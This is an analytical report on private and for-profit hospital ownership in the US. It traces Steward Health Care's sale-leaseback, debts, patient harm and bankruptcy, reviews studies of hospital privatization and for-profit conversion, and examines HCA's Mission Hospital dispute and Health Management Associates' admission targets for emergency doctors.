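Caritas Christi Health Care, which belonged to the Archdiocese of Boston, ran six nonprofit hospitals and was short of money. State officials had spent four years trying to help it find a new owner, according to *The Long, Twisting Tale of Steward Health Care* (Agarwal and Goldstein, 2026), a chronology from the Brookings Institution. Cerberus bought the hospitals in November 2010 for $895 million and kept Ralph de la Torre, a heart surgeon who already ran Caritas, as chief executive. The Massachusetts attorney general set conditions. Steward could not close any of the hospitals for three years, and it had to cover the pensions of some 13,000 present and past employees, pay down Caritas's debt and spend at least $400 million on buildings and equipment. Her office would monitor the company for five years.

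Steward bought five more Massachusetts hospitals in 2011 and 2012. At the end of 2014 it closed one of them, Quincy Medical Center, although it had agreed to keep the hospital open for five years. The attorney general accepted the closure on the condition that Steward keep an emergency department and some other services nearby for at least two years.

The monitoring ended in December 2015 with a report that Steward had broadly complied, though the parent company had made "substantial losses". Brookings' *Lessons from the collapse of Steward Health Care* reports that Nancy Kane, a Harvard professor who analysed the finances for the 2015 report, said the attorney general's office had played down how bad they were. Maura Healey, who was attorney general when that report came out and is now governor, told Brookings that it had been very clear about the problem.

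### From owner to tenant

Nine months after the monitoring ended, Steward announced a deal with Medical Properties Trust, a real estate investment trust (a company that owns rental property and sells shares to investors). *Declaration of John R. Castellano in Support of Debtors’ Chapter 11 Petitions* (Castellano, 2024), a sworn statement by Steward's chief restructuring officer, gives the details. Steward sold the trust five hospitals and rented them back, and it mortgaged four others in Massachusetts. The sale and mortgages brought in about $1.2 billion, and the trust paid another $50 million for a small stake in Steward. In 2018 Steward sold the trust the mortgaged hospitals as well. Many accounts merge these steps into a single sale, but the 2018 sale mattered because Steward, as a tenant, could no longer own those hospitals outright by paying off the mortgages.

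Cerberus took a $484 million dividend from the 2016 deal, according to Agarwal and Goldstein. That was nearly two-fifths of the deal's cash, and more than the $400 million the state had required Steward to invest in its hospitals.

The trust then helped pay for Steward's expansion. In 2017 Steward took over eight hospitals in Florida, Ohio and Pennsylvania, and merged with IASIS Healthcare, which had 18 more, in a $2 billion deal. This gave Steward 36 hospitals in ten states. The trust bought most of the new hospitals' land and buildings, so they joined Steward as tenants of the trust.

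Cerberus left in May 2020, when a group of Steward doctors led by de la Torre bought its majority stake with a $350 million note, a promise to pay later. In January 2021, Steward's parent company borrowed $335 million from the trust, Steward's landlord, to buy out Cerberus's note. Agarwal and Goldstein estimate that Cerberus earned $800 million over its decade at Steward. They add that de la Torre and the other new owners paid themselves a $111 million dividend.

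### How fixed rent squeezes suppliers and staff

Suppose a hospital takes in $150 million a year and spends $90 million on staff and $50 million on supplies and services, leaving $10 million. Its owner sells the building for $100 million and rents it back for $8 million a year, rising by 3% annually, so the hospital has $2 million left in the first year. It is no poorer as long as it keeps the $100 million, since the interest would cover much of the rent. If the owner takes $40 million as a dividend and spends the rest on buying other hospitals, the hospital still owes the rent but no longer has the sale money to help cover it. In the eleventh year the rent is $10.8 million, and the total rent paid exceeds the building's sale price.

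If income then falls by 5%, or $7.5 million, the hospital is $5.5 million short in its first year as a tenant. Without the sale, it would still have $2.5 million left, and in a worse year it could borrow against the building. Supplier bills are the easiest to postpone, because a landlord can evict the hospital and nurses leave if their pay stops. At first, the hospital pays about a tenth of those bills late. If income stays down, the amount it owes suppliers grows every year, until they demand cash in advance or take their goods back.

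By 2024 Steward was paying about $341 million a year in rent, under leases that ran to 2041 and rose by 2.5% to 3.5% annually. The pandemic had cut its earnings before rent by about $618 million in 2020 compared with 2019. The government advanced Steward $448.9 million against future Medicare payments, then recovered the money by withholding part of those payments. Steward had repaid about $400 million by December 2022.

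Suppliers began suing around this time. Brookings counted nine lawsuits over unpaid bills in 2022, nearly 60 in 2023 and 47 in the first months of 2024. The lawsuits contain only allegations, but Castellano's declaration puts Steward's total debt to suppliers at $979.4 million. About 70% of that was more than 120 days overdue, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication.

From December 2023 the trust let Steward postpone some of its rent, and by the bankruptcy Steward was $166.4 million behind, or about six months' rent. It owed its suppliers almost six times as much. Between April 2022 and July 2023 the trust also lent Steward $268 million. The loans kept hospitals open, but a tenant that borrows from its landlord is partly paying rent with the landlord's own money, which can hide for a while how little the tenant can afford.

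The effects on staff came later and were smaller. Steward cut 514 full-time jobs between August and October 2023. Castellano expected the cuts to save $34.9 million in 2024, about a tenth of the annual rent. When Steward filed for bankruptcy, it owed employees $68 million in pay and staffing agencies $47.7 million. Some of the $68 million may have been ordinary wages that were not yet due.

### Missing supplies and patient harm

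On 17 October 2023 Sungida Rashid, aged 39, gave birth at St. Elizabeth's Medical Center, a Steward hospital in Boston, and later began to bleed from her liver. Her doctors wanted to stop the bleeding with embolisation coils, small metal devices that block a blood vessel. The hospital had specialists who could place them but no coils. The supplier, to which Steward owed more than $2.5 million, had warned the hospital on 3 October that it would collect its stock, and did so around 12 October. Staff sent Rashid to another hospital, and she died the day after the birth. Jessica Bartlett revealed the case in the *Boston Globe* in January 2024.

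Inspectors acting for Medicare confirmed that the coils were missing because of unpaid bills. They cited the hospital for "immediate jeopardy", the most serious category, which covers failings that cause death or serious injury or easily could. They did not establish that coils would have saved Rashid, whose heart had already stopped once and who had lost about six litres of blood. A technician had passed on the supplier's warning before the coils were removed, and senior managers had heard about the removal, but the hospital could not pay the bill itself because the corporate office controlled all payments. In late January 2024, three months after the death, 12 of the 22 suppliers that stocked the hospital on the same terms were still withholding credit. The hospital was also turning away patients with a torn aorta because it could not get the heart valves needed for the operation.

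In March 2024, inspectors found a similar link between money and care at Sharon Regional Medical Center in Pennsylvania. The hospital lacked the proper supplies for 29 operations, and surgeons had to abandon two heart procedures partway through.

In other cases the link is weaker. Mearl Hodge, aged 90, died at Glenwood Regional Medical Center in Louisiana in 2022 after the leads of her heart monitor came loose and no nurse checked on her. The state health department confirmed the failings and fined Glenwood $1,750, but Steward's cheque for the fine bounced. The published findings do not show that Glenwood was short of nurses that day. At Good Samaritan Medical Center in Massachusetts, a nurses' union alleged that understaffing had led to preventable deaths. Federal officials confirmed dangerous overcrowding in the emergency waiting areas, which supports part of the complaint but does not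 prove that anyone died because of it.

Across the chain, inspectors recorded 13 failings in 2020 and 108 in 2024. The 2024 figure, per hospital, was about three and a half times the latest national average. Some of the rise may reflect closer attention, since complaints prompt these inspections and Steward was in the news by 2024. Medicare's regular quality figures hardly moved. Brookings found that Steward's averages for serious complications, pneumonia deaths and readmissions stayed close to the national ones until the end. *The Steward Health Care Report*, from Senator Markey's office, describes much longer emergency waits at only some of the hospitals. A missing coil can kill one patient without changing a hospital's death rate, so a regulator who watched only the averages would have had little warning.

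### Bankruptcy and closures

Steward filed for bankruptcy on 6 May 2024. Its lawyers at Weil put its liabilities at $9.2 billion, but $6.6 billion of this was rent, nearly all of it not yet due and covering the years up to 2041. Loans came to about $1.2 billion, some on desperate terms. In February 2024, lenders including the trust had agreed to lend $150 million if Steward repaid 1.85 times that sum, and less than three months later it owed them $274.5 million.

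Steward had already closed hospitals in Ohio, Arizona, Texas and Massachusetts. In August 2024 it closed two more in Massachusetts, Carney and Nashoba Valley, after telling the court that nobody had made a qualified bid. Local officials and residents who studied Nashoba Valley's closure reported longer ambulance rides and more strain on neighbouring hospitals.

In August Steward also sued the trust, alleging that it was disrupting the sale of the remaining hospitals by refusing to sell the property or sign new leases with buyers. The trust responded that Steward was trying to extract more value from it by forcing it into unfavourable agreements with those buyers. They settled in September. Healthcare Dive reported that the trust gave up about $7.5 billion in claims and let Steward use $395 million from a Florida sale to pay its creditors, while Steward gave up its right to sue the trust.

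New operators took over the other 29 hospitals, but some soon closed or suspended care. Sharon Regional closed in January 2025 and reopened under a nonprofit in March. Two Ohio hospitals suspended patient care for months that spring. Orlando Health closed Rockledge Hospital in Florida within months of buying it, because its engineers had concluded that repairs would cost more than a new building.

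The property turned out to be worth much less than investors had thought. A 2021 deal valued Steward's Massachusetts hospitals at $1.78 billion. After the bankruptcy, Apollo Global Management, an investment firm that had lent money for that deal, claimed that the St. Elizabeth's property alone was worth $200 million, but settled with the state for $66 million. A rented hospital's value depends heavily on the rent its tenant has promised, and Steward had promised more than it could pay.

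### The owners' defence

Castellano, who spoke for the company, blamed Steward's failure on the pandemic, rising wages and low public payment rates. Government programmes, which paid well below private insurers, accounted for about 69% of its patient revenue before discounts. Supporters of the 2010 deal can add that it rescued hospitals nobody else wanted. That is largely true of the first years, as the attorney general's report found that Steward had kept the Caritas system intact through 2015. The rescue also makes Steward unusual, since private equity investors more often choose hospitals that do not need rescuing, according to *The Government Built It, and the Private Sector Came*.

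The wage argument also has some merit. Steward's spending on clinical staff rose from $2.9 billion in 2019 to $3.4 billion in 2022, an increase larger than its rent bill. The figures are not fully comparable because Steward bought five Florida hospitals in between, but rent alone probably did not cause the company's collapse.

The pandemic explains less, because Steward was losing money long before it. Brookings found that individual hospitals reported operating margins above 5% to Medicare from 2012 to 2022, while the whole company's audited accounts showed losses in all but two of those years. The figures differed because Steward moved many of the hospitals' expenses to its head office. The audited losses weaken the criticism that selling the land ruined a healthy chain, but they also make the owners' dividends harder to defend. The two payouts totaled $595 million, about three-fifths of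 what Steward owed its suppliers at the end.

Low public payment rates would have strained these hospitals under any owner, and the new operators face the same rates. Most have kept going, which suggests that Steward's rent and debts were a large part of the problem. The comparison is imperfect, because Massachusetts gave some of the new operators public money and the trust had released Steward from its old leases. Most likely, the owners took over weak hospitals and removed the property and cash that could have carried them through a bad period.

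### How typical Steward was

*Trends in Real Estate Investment Trust Ownership of US Health Care Properties* found that real estate investment trusts owned about 3% of American hospitals in 2021. It described sale proceeds following the same route, to a holding company and then to investors as dividends. It also reported that no research had yet measured how trust ownership affects quality, costs or a hospital's financial security. The evidence linking land sales to harm at Steward therefore comes from that one chain's records, and a hospital that kept the proceeds might fare quite differently.

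Evidence on resale is somewhat better. When Steward bought IASIS, which already had private equity backing, the hospitals passed from one private equity owner to another. Kannan and Song found that after sales of this kind, operating margins fell by 8.4 percentage points relative to hospitals sold to other for-profit buyers. The confidence interval is wide, from 1 to nearly 16 points. Margins fell because spending rose by $316 per available bed per day and revenue did not rise. This does not fit the usual picture of owners who cut costs. Higher rent or fees could explain the extra spending, but so could more spending on care.

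The Senate Budget Committee published a bipartisan report on private equity in hospitals in January 2025. Georgetown CHIR's *Bipartisan Reports Indicate It’s Time to Take Action Against Private Equity* explains that the report covers Leonard Green & Partners, which invested in the Prospect chain, and Apollo, which invested in Lifepoint. It does not cover Steward, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Investigators examined more than a million pages of documents and concluded that the private equity model appears to threaten the country's health care infrastructure, according to The Fiscal Times' *Bipartisan Senate Report Slams Private Equity Involvement Healthcare* (2025). The documents are strong evidence about those two firms, but the senators picked them because of concerns about their deals, so the report cannot show how common such harm is.

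### The Massachusetts law

Massachusetts had no power to review the 2016 property deal because the deal counted as a real estate transaction. The state also could not get Steward's full accounts. A state data agency fined the company more than $300,000 for withholding them, but the agency's former director told Brookings that the fines were too small to matter.

Governor Healey signed a law in January 2025 that addresses both gaps. The state will no longer license a hospital if a real estate investment trust owns its main campus, although existing arrangements may continue. The law raised the maximum penalty for withholding financial data from $1,000 to $25,000 per violation. State agencies will collect more data on private equity deals and review those deals more closely. Private equity firms and real estate investment trusts must also appear at an annual public hearing on health costs.

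The law would probably have stopped Steward from selling its Massachusetts campuses. It might not have stopped the $484 million dividend, because an owner can still mortgage a hospital and pay itself from the loan. It also applies only in Massachusetts, and Brookings found that no other state where Steward had operated had changed its law on hospital sales.

### Cases against Steward's executives

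In September 2024 the Senate unanimously voted to hold de la Torre in contempt for defying a subpoena to testify about Steward. He resigned days later and sued the committee, arguing that it was violating his right not to incriminate himself. Courts have dismissed his suit twice. In August 2026, nearly two years after the Senate referred him for possible prosecution, two senators were still asking the Justice Department for an update (Mukherjee, 2026, *Cassidy, Sanders press DOJ on former Steward CEO’s contempt referral*).

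Federal agents seized the phone of Steward's former CEO in late 2024 as part of a corruption investigation, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Serve Warrant, Seize Phone Of Former Steward Health Care CEO*. In July 2025 what remained of Steward sued him and three others for "greed and bad faith misconduct", alleging that they had spent company money on themselves. His spokeswoman denied it.

The most serious case is in Malta, where Steward began running several public hospitals in 2018. *Maħruġ mandat ta’ arrest internazzjonali kontra l-eks kap ta’ Steward Health Care* (Illum, 27 November 2026) reported that a court had refused to halt criminal proceedings against de la Torre and that Malta had issued an international warrant for his arrest. *Arrest warrant issued for de la Torre in Malta* (Sullivan, 2026) reported that the charges concern alleged bribery over the hospital contract. He has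 not stood trial on them, and has denied a whistleblower's claim that he boasted of swaying Maltese officials with bags of money. Two months earlier, another Maltese court had ordered Steward's local company to pay more than €154,000 for unpaid hospital meals (*Steward ordered to pay €154,000 in unpaid hospital catering bills*, The Malta Independent, 2026).

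## Hospitals converted from public or nonprofit ownership

Cerberus's purchase of Caritas Christi was a conversion, in which control of a hospital passes from public to private or from nonprofit to for-profit hands. Many conversions involve no private equity. The new operator may be another nonprofit, a publicly traded chain or a management company paid a monthly fee, and it may have no plan to sell. Conversions therefore help separate the effects of private control from those of heavy debt and a quick resale.

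### How governments gave up hospitals

State and local governments controlled 27% of US hospital beds in 1983 and 17% in 2019. *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies 258 general hospitals that passed from public to private control between 2000 and 2018. That was almost a quarter of the public hospitals in its 1999 data, and six times the number that closed.

In nearly 60% of these privatizations, the government kept the land and buildings and brought in a private operator, most often a management firm on a fixed monthly fee. In the others, it sold the hospital, leased it out for a long term or formed a joint venture. Only 28% of the deals put a for-profit company in charge, and typically a county handed its hospital to a nonprofit.

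Duggan and colleagues compared these hospitals with 802 public ones that kept the same ownership. They chose comparison hospitals at least 15 miles from any privatized one, because patients switching between nearby hospitals would distort the comparison. Their difference-in-differences analysis covered the five years before each privatization and up to five years after, excluding the year it happened. Survey data had suggested 354 privatizations, and they kept only those they could confirm from news reports and other records.

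Before privatization, the two groups followed similar trends, but the privatized hospitals had 22% fewer beds and spent 17% less per patient. They were already lean, so the private managers had less obvious waste to cut.

### Where the money came from

Before conversion, the average privatized hospital lost about $335 per patient, or 4% of its revenue. Afterwards, revenue per patient rose by nearly 6%, or about $485, turning the loss into a small surplus. Spending on staff fell by 9% per patient. Total cost per patient fell by only 3%, which could be due to chance.

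Part of the extra revenue came from patient selection. Total admissions fell by 8%, and the hospitals closed beds to match. Medicaid admissions fell by 15%, while Medicare admissions fell by about 5%, a drop that could be due to chance. Admissions of all other patients, privately insured and uninsured combined, fell by 14%, though this result did not hold in one of the paper's checks.

In California from 2008 to 2010, hospital operators had a financial reason to prefer some patients to others. An average inpatient stay brought in $23,500 from a private insurer, $16,360 from Medicare, $13,900 from Medicaid and $7,160 from a patient without insurance.

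The same figures suggest that selection explains less than half of the gain. At California's rates, the drops in the three groups' admissions would raise average revenue per stay by less than 0.5%. If every patient lost from the mixed group had been uninsured, the rise would still be just under 3%. This rough calculation relies on one state's inpatient rates, but it leaves about half of the 6% for higher prices or better-paid treatments. In the latest version of the paper, Duggan and colleagues find that private operators raised prices and favoured profitable services as well as profitable patients.

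The hospitals also employed 8% fewer staff per patient. The average hospital cut about 70 full-time jobs, or 13.5% of its workforce, about 31 because it treated fewer patients and 38 because it used fewer staff per patient. Over 90% of the reduction in staff per patient was in a varied group of jobs, from technicians to accountants and managers. Contract workers did not replace the lost staff.

The number of nurses per patient did not change, but a hospital that treats 6% fewer patients at the same ratio employs about 6% fewer nurses. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, said in its summary that privatization did not affect nursing staffs, which is true of the ratio.

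Some of the Medicaid patients whom the privatized hospitals stopped admitting seem not to have been admitted elsewhere. Medicaid admissions across local markets fell by about 4%, roughly the drop expected if neighbouring hospitals did not make up for any of the privatized hospitals' cuts. The estimate is imprecise and is statistically significant only when the model adjusts for local conditions such as poverty. Admissions of other patients barely changed across the market.

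Medicaid admissions fell much more, by 12%, where local hospitals faced little competition, and neighbouring hospitals there also cut theirs. Some of the lost stays may have been unnecessary, according to the 2023 paper, but that was probably not the main reason, because admissions would then have fallen by similar amounts everywhere. They fell mainly where competition was weak or poverty was high.

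### Deaths and savings

The January 2023 version of the paper was mainly about this loss of access. It did not measure deaths, and it suggested quality of care as a topic for later research. In the revision, Duggan and colleagues used more patient records and found that deaths rose after privatization among people aged 65 and over. Deaths also rose among those aged 55 to 64, particularly in low-income areas. The researchers estimate that by the end of the period the 258 privatizations were causing about 920 additional deaths and saving local governments $694 million each year. The revision also gives more weight to job cuts as a source of profit, which the 2023 version had attributed mainly to higher revenue per patient.

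The conversions may have harmed the two age groups in different ways. Medicare admissions hardly fell, so the rise in deaths among older patients suggests that hospital care got worse. People aged 55 to 64 mostly have private insurance, Medicaid or no coverage, so some of them may have died because they were never admitted.

It is less clear how care for older patients got worse, especially if nurses per patient really did hold steady. Losing technicians could leave the same nurses with more work, and closing a service could make patients travel further for treatment. Patient selection is an unlikely explanation because it usually makes a hospital's death rate look better.

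The savings come to about $754,000 per additional death. American agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they weigh safety rules, and by that standard the savings are far too small. But that standard is for an average adult, and many of the people who died were old and ill. Health economists often value a year of healthy life at $100,000 to $150,000, which makes $754,000 equivalent to between five and seven and a half healthy years. If the people who died would otherwise have had more healthy years than that on average, the privatizations cost more than they saved.

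Even this comparison overstates the case for privatization, because the $694 million is a saving for local governments and not for society as a whole. The hospitals needed less public money partly because insurers paid them more, which moved the cost to people who buy insurance, and partly because they admitted fewer poor patients, which may have moved the cost to those patients.

The estimate of 920 deaths a year is less secure than the findings on revenue and admissions. Governments chose which hospitals to privatize, and Duggan and colleagues caution that they had no natural experiment to rule out other causes. A county in decline may be more likely to give up its hospital, and its death rate might have risen anyway. Revenue and admissions, however, changed abruptly in the year after privatization, and adjusting for local poverty and unemployment made little difference to those results.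 The estimated deaths amount to only three or four per hospital per year across 258 hospitals. An average privatized hospital admitted about 1,400 Medicare patients a year, so even if all the deaths were among these patients, their death rate would have risen by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A small unnoticed difference between the privatized and comparison hospitals could therefore change the total a good deal.

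### Nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit

Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha reached a more reassuring result in *JAMA* in 2014 about a different kind of conversion, from nonprofit to for-profit status. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds*, they compared 237 hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 that did not, over the two years before and the two years after each conversion.

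Profit margins improved at hospitals that converted to for-profit status. HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014) reports no effect on death rates among traditional Medicare patients or on process measures, which record whether staff gave patients the recommended care. The share of poor and minority patients also did not change. Jha told the Harvard Gazette (2014) that for anyone trying to improve hospital care, a focus on for-profit or nonprofit status "is a distraction".

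The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status* notes that studies of the 1990s generally linked conversion to higher margins but also higher mortality. So the 2014 result is better evidence about hospitals that converted in the 2000s than about for-profit conversion in general.

Joynt's and Duggan's teams can both be right, mainly because the hospitals they studied differed before conversion. A public hospital admits more Medicaid and uninsured patients than private hospitals do, including nonprofit ones, and the government that owns it covers the losses. When a private operator takes over and that subsidy shrinks, the operator has to make up the difference. A nonprofit hospital has usually already had to find patients and prices that cover its costs, so switching to for-profit status may have much less effect on whom it admits or how many people it employs.

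This reading emphasizes who covers a hospital's losses, which fits the fact that most of Duggan's new operators were nonprofits. On this reading, Jha's remark holds up fairly well for the choice between nonprofit and for-profit, but much less well for the choice between public and private. In the 2023 version, nonprofit operators cut total admissions by 14.6%, while for-profit operators increased theirs by 6.6% and shifted their patient mix further away from Medicaid. Duggan and colleagues do not rely on this breakdown, because the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two kinds of operator differ.

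Differences in study design may also explain some of the gap. Joynt's team followed hospitals for two years after conversion, and Duggan's followed them for up to five. This difference probably matters less than the size of the effect, because revenue and admissions changed quickly after privatization. An increase of a quarter of a percentage point in the death rate is easy to miss among 237 hospitals, so a finding of "no difference" is compatible with a small harm.

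### Evidence from other countries

Goodair and Reeves (2024) reviewed research from a range of high-income countries in *The effect of health-care privatisation on the quality of care*, published in *The Lancet Public Health*. They found 13 longitudinal studies, which measured care at the same hospitals or in the same regions before and after privatization. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that more privatization generally went with worse quality, and that hospitals that moved from public to private ownership tended to make higher profits. None of the studies found clearly positive effects on patients' health.

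That agrees with Duggan's results in direction but gives little indication of the size of the effect. The studies measured different things, including staffing levels, doctors' workload, patients' insurance and avoidable hospital admissions, and only some of these are health outcomes. A hospital that admits fewer poor patients has reduced access, but it may treat the patients it does admit as well as before.

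The review also combines different kinds of privatization. Much of what Goodair and Reeves cover is outsourcing, where a government still pays for care but hires a private company to provide it. This is closer to the contract in Hart and colleagues' model than to a county selling its hospital. The review's standard of "clearly positive effects" is demanding, because a study that found fewer deaths but more readmissions would not meet it. The review is good evidence against the claim that privatization reliably improves care, but weaker evidence that any particular sale will do harm.

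### Mission Hospital and its conditions

If private operators cut whatever the contract leaves out, a seller can try to put more into the contract. Mission Health, a nonprofit that ran Mission Hospital in Asheville and several smaller hospitals in the mountains of western North Carolina, sold its hospitals to HCA in 2019. HCA had long since returned to the stock market, so this was a conversion to ordinary for-profit ownership. The state attorney general, who oversees the sale of charitable assets, negotiated conditions. HCA promised to keep certain services at Mission for ten years, including emergency and cancer care, and the deal provided for an independent monitor to check that it did.

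A monitor can easily confirm that a cancer unit is open, but it is harder to tell whether the unit has enough doctors and nurses, and a promise to keep the service does not ensure that it does. HCA has argued that it agreed to provide the services and did not guarantee a particular standard of quality. The case is close to a textbook example of Hart and colleagues' problem because the dispute is over the part of quality that the parties did not write down.

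*The murky future of Mission* (Livingston, 2026) reports that Medicare's regulators issued four "immediate jeopardy" warnings at Mission in five years, the same category that inspectors used at Steward's St. Elizabeth's. Staff and local residents also complain of short staffing, poor security and ten preventable deaths in 18 months. Mark Hall, a law professor at Wake Forest University, found in a 2024 study that Mission Health's profits rose after it cut staff.

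Kerri Wilson, a heart nurse who has worked at Mission for ten years, told Livingston that her family watched her father around the clock when he was a patient there because they did not feel he would be safe. Wilson belongs to the nurses' union, which formed a year after the sale and has its own disputes with HCA. The federal warnings carry more weight because they come from a source without that interest. But they do not show how Mission would have fared as a nonprofit, since a hospital that takes the region's worst injuries has more chances to make a fatal mistake, and the pandemic began a year after the sale.

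Medicare's strongest penalty is to stop paying a hospital, but that threat is hardly credible at Mission, the only Level I trauma centre (the top category for severe injuries) in western North Carolina. Mission serves 18 counties, and cutting it off from Medicare and Medicaid would leave many people there without adequate care. Livingston describes the result as a "merry-go-round" of enforcement with no clear end. Mission's lack of competitors also protects it from losing patients, who have few alternatives.

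Josh Stein, then North Carolina's attorney general, sued HCA in December 2023, alleging that it had broken the Mission Hospital purchase agreement by letting emergency and cancer care decline. His successor, Jeff Jackson, took over the case. In July 2026 a judge of the state's Business Court allowed only "portions" of the lawsuit to go to trial, according to Kokai's *Retiring judge allows Jackson's Asheville hospital lawsuit to proceed* (2026). Jackson said that HCA had tried every argument to have the case thrown out and failed, according to Sonmez's *Judge allows NC attorney general's lawsuit against HCA over Mission Hospital* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether HCA had broken the agreement.

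In October 2026, North Carolina Health News reported in *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state’s authority to enforce purchase* that HCA was disputing the state's authority to enforce the purchase agreement. Julie Mayfield, a state senator, called the move "grasping at straws". If a court sides with HCA, the state will no longer be able to enforce the promises, which had a little over two years of the ten still to run. Even if the state wins, a long trial and appeals could use up much of that time.

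## Health Management Associates: admission targets for emergency doctors

Executives at Health Management Associates (HMA), a for-profit chain, stated their admission target for emergency doctors as a percentage, whereas HCA's critics in Asheville have to infer what that company wants from its staff. HMA was publicly traded and owned about 70 hospitals in 15 states, mostly in rural areas. *Hospitals* (2012), the transcript of a CBS News *60 Minutes* investigation, reports that HMA grew by buying small, struggling hospitals and filling their empty beds.

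In a September 2018 agreement, the Justice Department (2018) promised not to prosecute HMA if the company met certain conditions. HMA accepted an attached Statement of Facts as true and agreed never to contradict it in public, so the main facts of this case are not in dispute. Much of the finer detail comes from unproven allegations in Meyer and Cowling's *Complaint* (2011), a lawsuit by two insiders. Jacqueline Meyer managed emergency contracts at 20 HMA hospitals for EmCare, a company that supplies doctors. Michael Cowling ran HMA hospitals in Pennsylvania and North Carolina.

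### The benchmarks

HMA admitted that from about September 2008 its executives set mandatory admission rates for every hospital. Doctors were to admit 15% to 20% of all emergency patients, depending on the hospital, and 50% of those aged 65 and over. The executives set these rates "solely to increase HMA revenue", without considering how sick each hospital's patients were or what it could treat. Most HMA hospitals had no major trauma centre and no round-the-clock specialists for heart attacks or strokes. Such hospitals would normally transfer their sickest patients and admit a smaller share than average.

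Meyer and Cowling cite national figures for 2008, when rural hospitals admitted 9.8% of their emergency patients and American hospitals overall admitted 41% of those aged 65 and over. HMA had many hospitals in Florida, where patients tend to be older, so the rural average may be a little low for comparison. The benchmarks were also high relative to individual hospitals' usual rates. Chester Regional, an 82-bed hospital in South Carolina, usually admitted between 8% and 12%. Its managers proposed a budget based on 12%, but a divisional vice-president allegedly set the figure at 18%.

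### Why the target paid

Medicare pays on average at least three times as much for an admission as for outpatient care, according to the Justice Department's *Two Physician Groups Pay Over $33 Million to Resolve Claims Involving HMA*. For short stays, a hospital receives about $3,400 more for admitting a patient than for observing one, based on HHS OIG averages.

If a hospital that sees 20,000 emergency patients a year raises its admission rate from 10% to 16%, it admits 1,200 more people. If all of them are Medicare patients whom doctors would otherwise have kept under observation, the hospital earns about $4.1 million more a year for much the same care, in beds that would have been empty. HMA's managers made similar calculations. In an October 2008 email to hospital chiefs, the chief operating officer called the emergency department reports "the key to unlocking the revenue potential",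 according to Meyer and Cowling. The chief operating officer assumed net revenue of $5,000 per case and wrote that the real figure was substantially higher.

### How the pressure reached a doctor

If a 70-year-old came to an HMA emergency department feeling dizzy, a nurse would enter the complaint and the patient's age into a computer. Meyer and Cowling allege that the software, called Pro-Med, then ordered a set of tests before any doctor had seen the patient, and that HMA expected doctors to order at least 85% of the tests on its list. More tests meant more chances of an abnormal result that could justify admission. One divisional president allegedly told doctors to "fish 'til you catch". The Statement of Facts does not cover the tests, but it covers the steps that followed.

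The software flagged patients who met pre-programmed criteria for admission. A doctor who thought a flagged patient could go home had to override the software. Jeff Hamby, who worked in an HMA emergency department in Arkansas, told CBS News that choosing "Home" brought up a warning that the patient met the criteria and a question about whether to override.

HMA tracked each doctor's admissions and overrides in a daily "Physician's Activity Report", and a colour-coded scorecard showed in red who had missed the admission benchmark. Some hospitals posted the scorecards in the doctors' workspace. Some also gave failing grades to doctors who overrode the software too often, which Meyer and Cowling say meant 35% of the time or more.

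Hospital administrators then questioned the doctors at daily meetings about overrides and "missed" admissions. Some threatened to fire doctors who did not admit more patients. Meyer and Cowling allege that these administrators had no medical training and that staff called the meetings "daily inquisitions".

HMA's executives ranked the emergency departments by admission rate in "Forced Rank Reports", with a line separating those that had met the month's benchmark from those that had not. They warned administrators whose departments fell below the line that they would lose their jobs unless rates rose, and they fired some who would not challenge doctors' decisions. At Carlisle Regional in Pennsylvania, the chief executive allegedly told Meyer that he would "rather be testifying in court" than tell his wife he had lost his job.

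HMA hired outside firms to supply its emergency doctors, including one that the Statement of Facts calls only "Company A". Under the usual contract with that firm, a hospital's chief executive could have any emergency doctor removed at any time without giving a reason. Company A dismissed doctors at HMA's request, as well as some of its own managers who refused to cooperate.

Executives also told administrators to press doctors not to use observation. Some hospitals removed the option from their admission paperwork for a time. A doctor who was uneasy about sending the dizzy patient home could then only admit them.

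Another safeguard was that emergency doctors could usually only recommend admission, which the patient's own doctor or a hospital physician had to approve. HMA set benchmarks for calls to patients' own doctors and had emergency doctors with low admission rates trained to "sell admissions" on the phone. These doctors were to tell the other doctor that the patient should be admitted, without asking for advice, so the call no longer worked as a second opinion.

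At certain hospitals HMA paid bonuses to doctors who met the benchmarks for overrides and calls. The evidence on whether the bonuses raised admissions is mixed, and all of it comes from Meyer and Cowling. At Carolina Pines, in South Carolina, the admission rate fell from about 20% to 11% after the hospital ended its bonuses in April 2010. The hospital also dismissed its emergency medical director that month, so the end of the bonuses may not explain the whole fall. At Heart of Lancaster, in Pennsylvania, similar bonuses did not raise admissions, and the chief executive complained that doctors were not selling them. The threat of dismissal may have influenced doctors more than the bonuses did.

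None of this required an executive to order a particular admission. HMA said in 2012 that nobody had identified a case in which an executive overrode a doctor's medical judgment (quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *HMA disputes admissions 'quotas' in 60 Minutes investigation*). That may well have been true. Doctors made every decision, but the company made it harder for them to send patients home.

### What happened to patients

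HMA admitted that doctors recommended and made medically unnecessary admissions "in certain instances", but did not say how many. In 2012 Alan Levine, an executive vice-president, told CBS News that the company had no admission quotas, and that its admission rates had not changed in four years and were near or below industry averages. The Statement of Facts contradicts the first claim but does not address the second. If rates were flat, many doctors may have resisted the pressure, or the targets may have kept HMA's rate from falling while other hospitals moved patients into observation. The Carolina Pines case suggests that the pressure could greatly change admissions at a single hospital, but it does not show what happened across the chain.

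No one has measured whether the targets harmed patients. An unnecessary stay exposes an older patient to infections, falls and delirium, and usually leads to a larger bill. Hardly any of the more than 100 current and former employees who spoke to CBS News complained about the quality of care. This is only weak reassurance, because staff would notice a botched operation but probably not a slight rise in infections. Individual allegations add little evidence. According to Relias Media's *HMA accused of scheme to increase admissions*, another lawsuit described an infant admitted for fever with a recorded temperature of 98.7°F (37.1°C), which is normal. Even if the account is accurate, it does not show whether the child was harmed.

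HMA's case also involved fraud, which limits its use as evidence about other targets. The executives wanted revenue, and the benchmarks measured it fairly well. Targets set in good faith can also lead to needless admissions, for example when staff admit a patient to meet a time limit, but the motives and remedies are different.

### How this differed from decision support

Ordinary decision-support software also compares patients with criteria and warns the doctor. Meyer and Cowling say that the developer of HMA's criteria meant them only to guide staff in screening patients. Counting overrides can be sensible too, because a doctor who dismisses every warning will eventually send home someone seriously ill.

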